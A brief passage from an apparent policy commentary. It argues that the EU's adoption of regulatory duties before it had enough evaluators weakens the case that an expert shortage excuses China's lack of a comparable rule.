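The European example also makes a shortage of experts a weaker excuse for China's lack of a rule. The EU adopted its duties before it had enough evaluators to check every company's claims, and it has been hiring them since.
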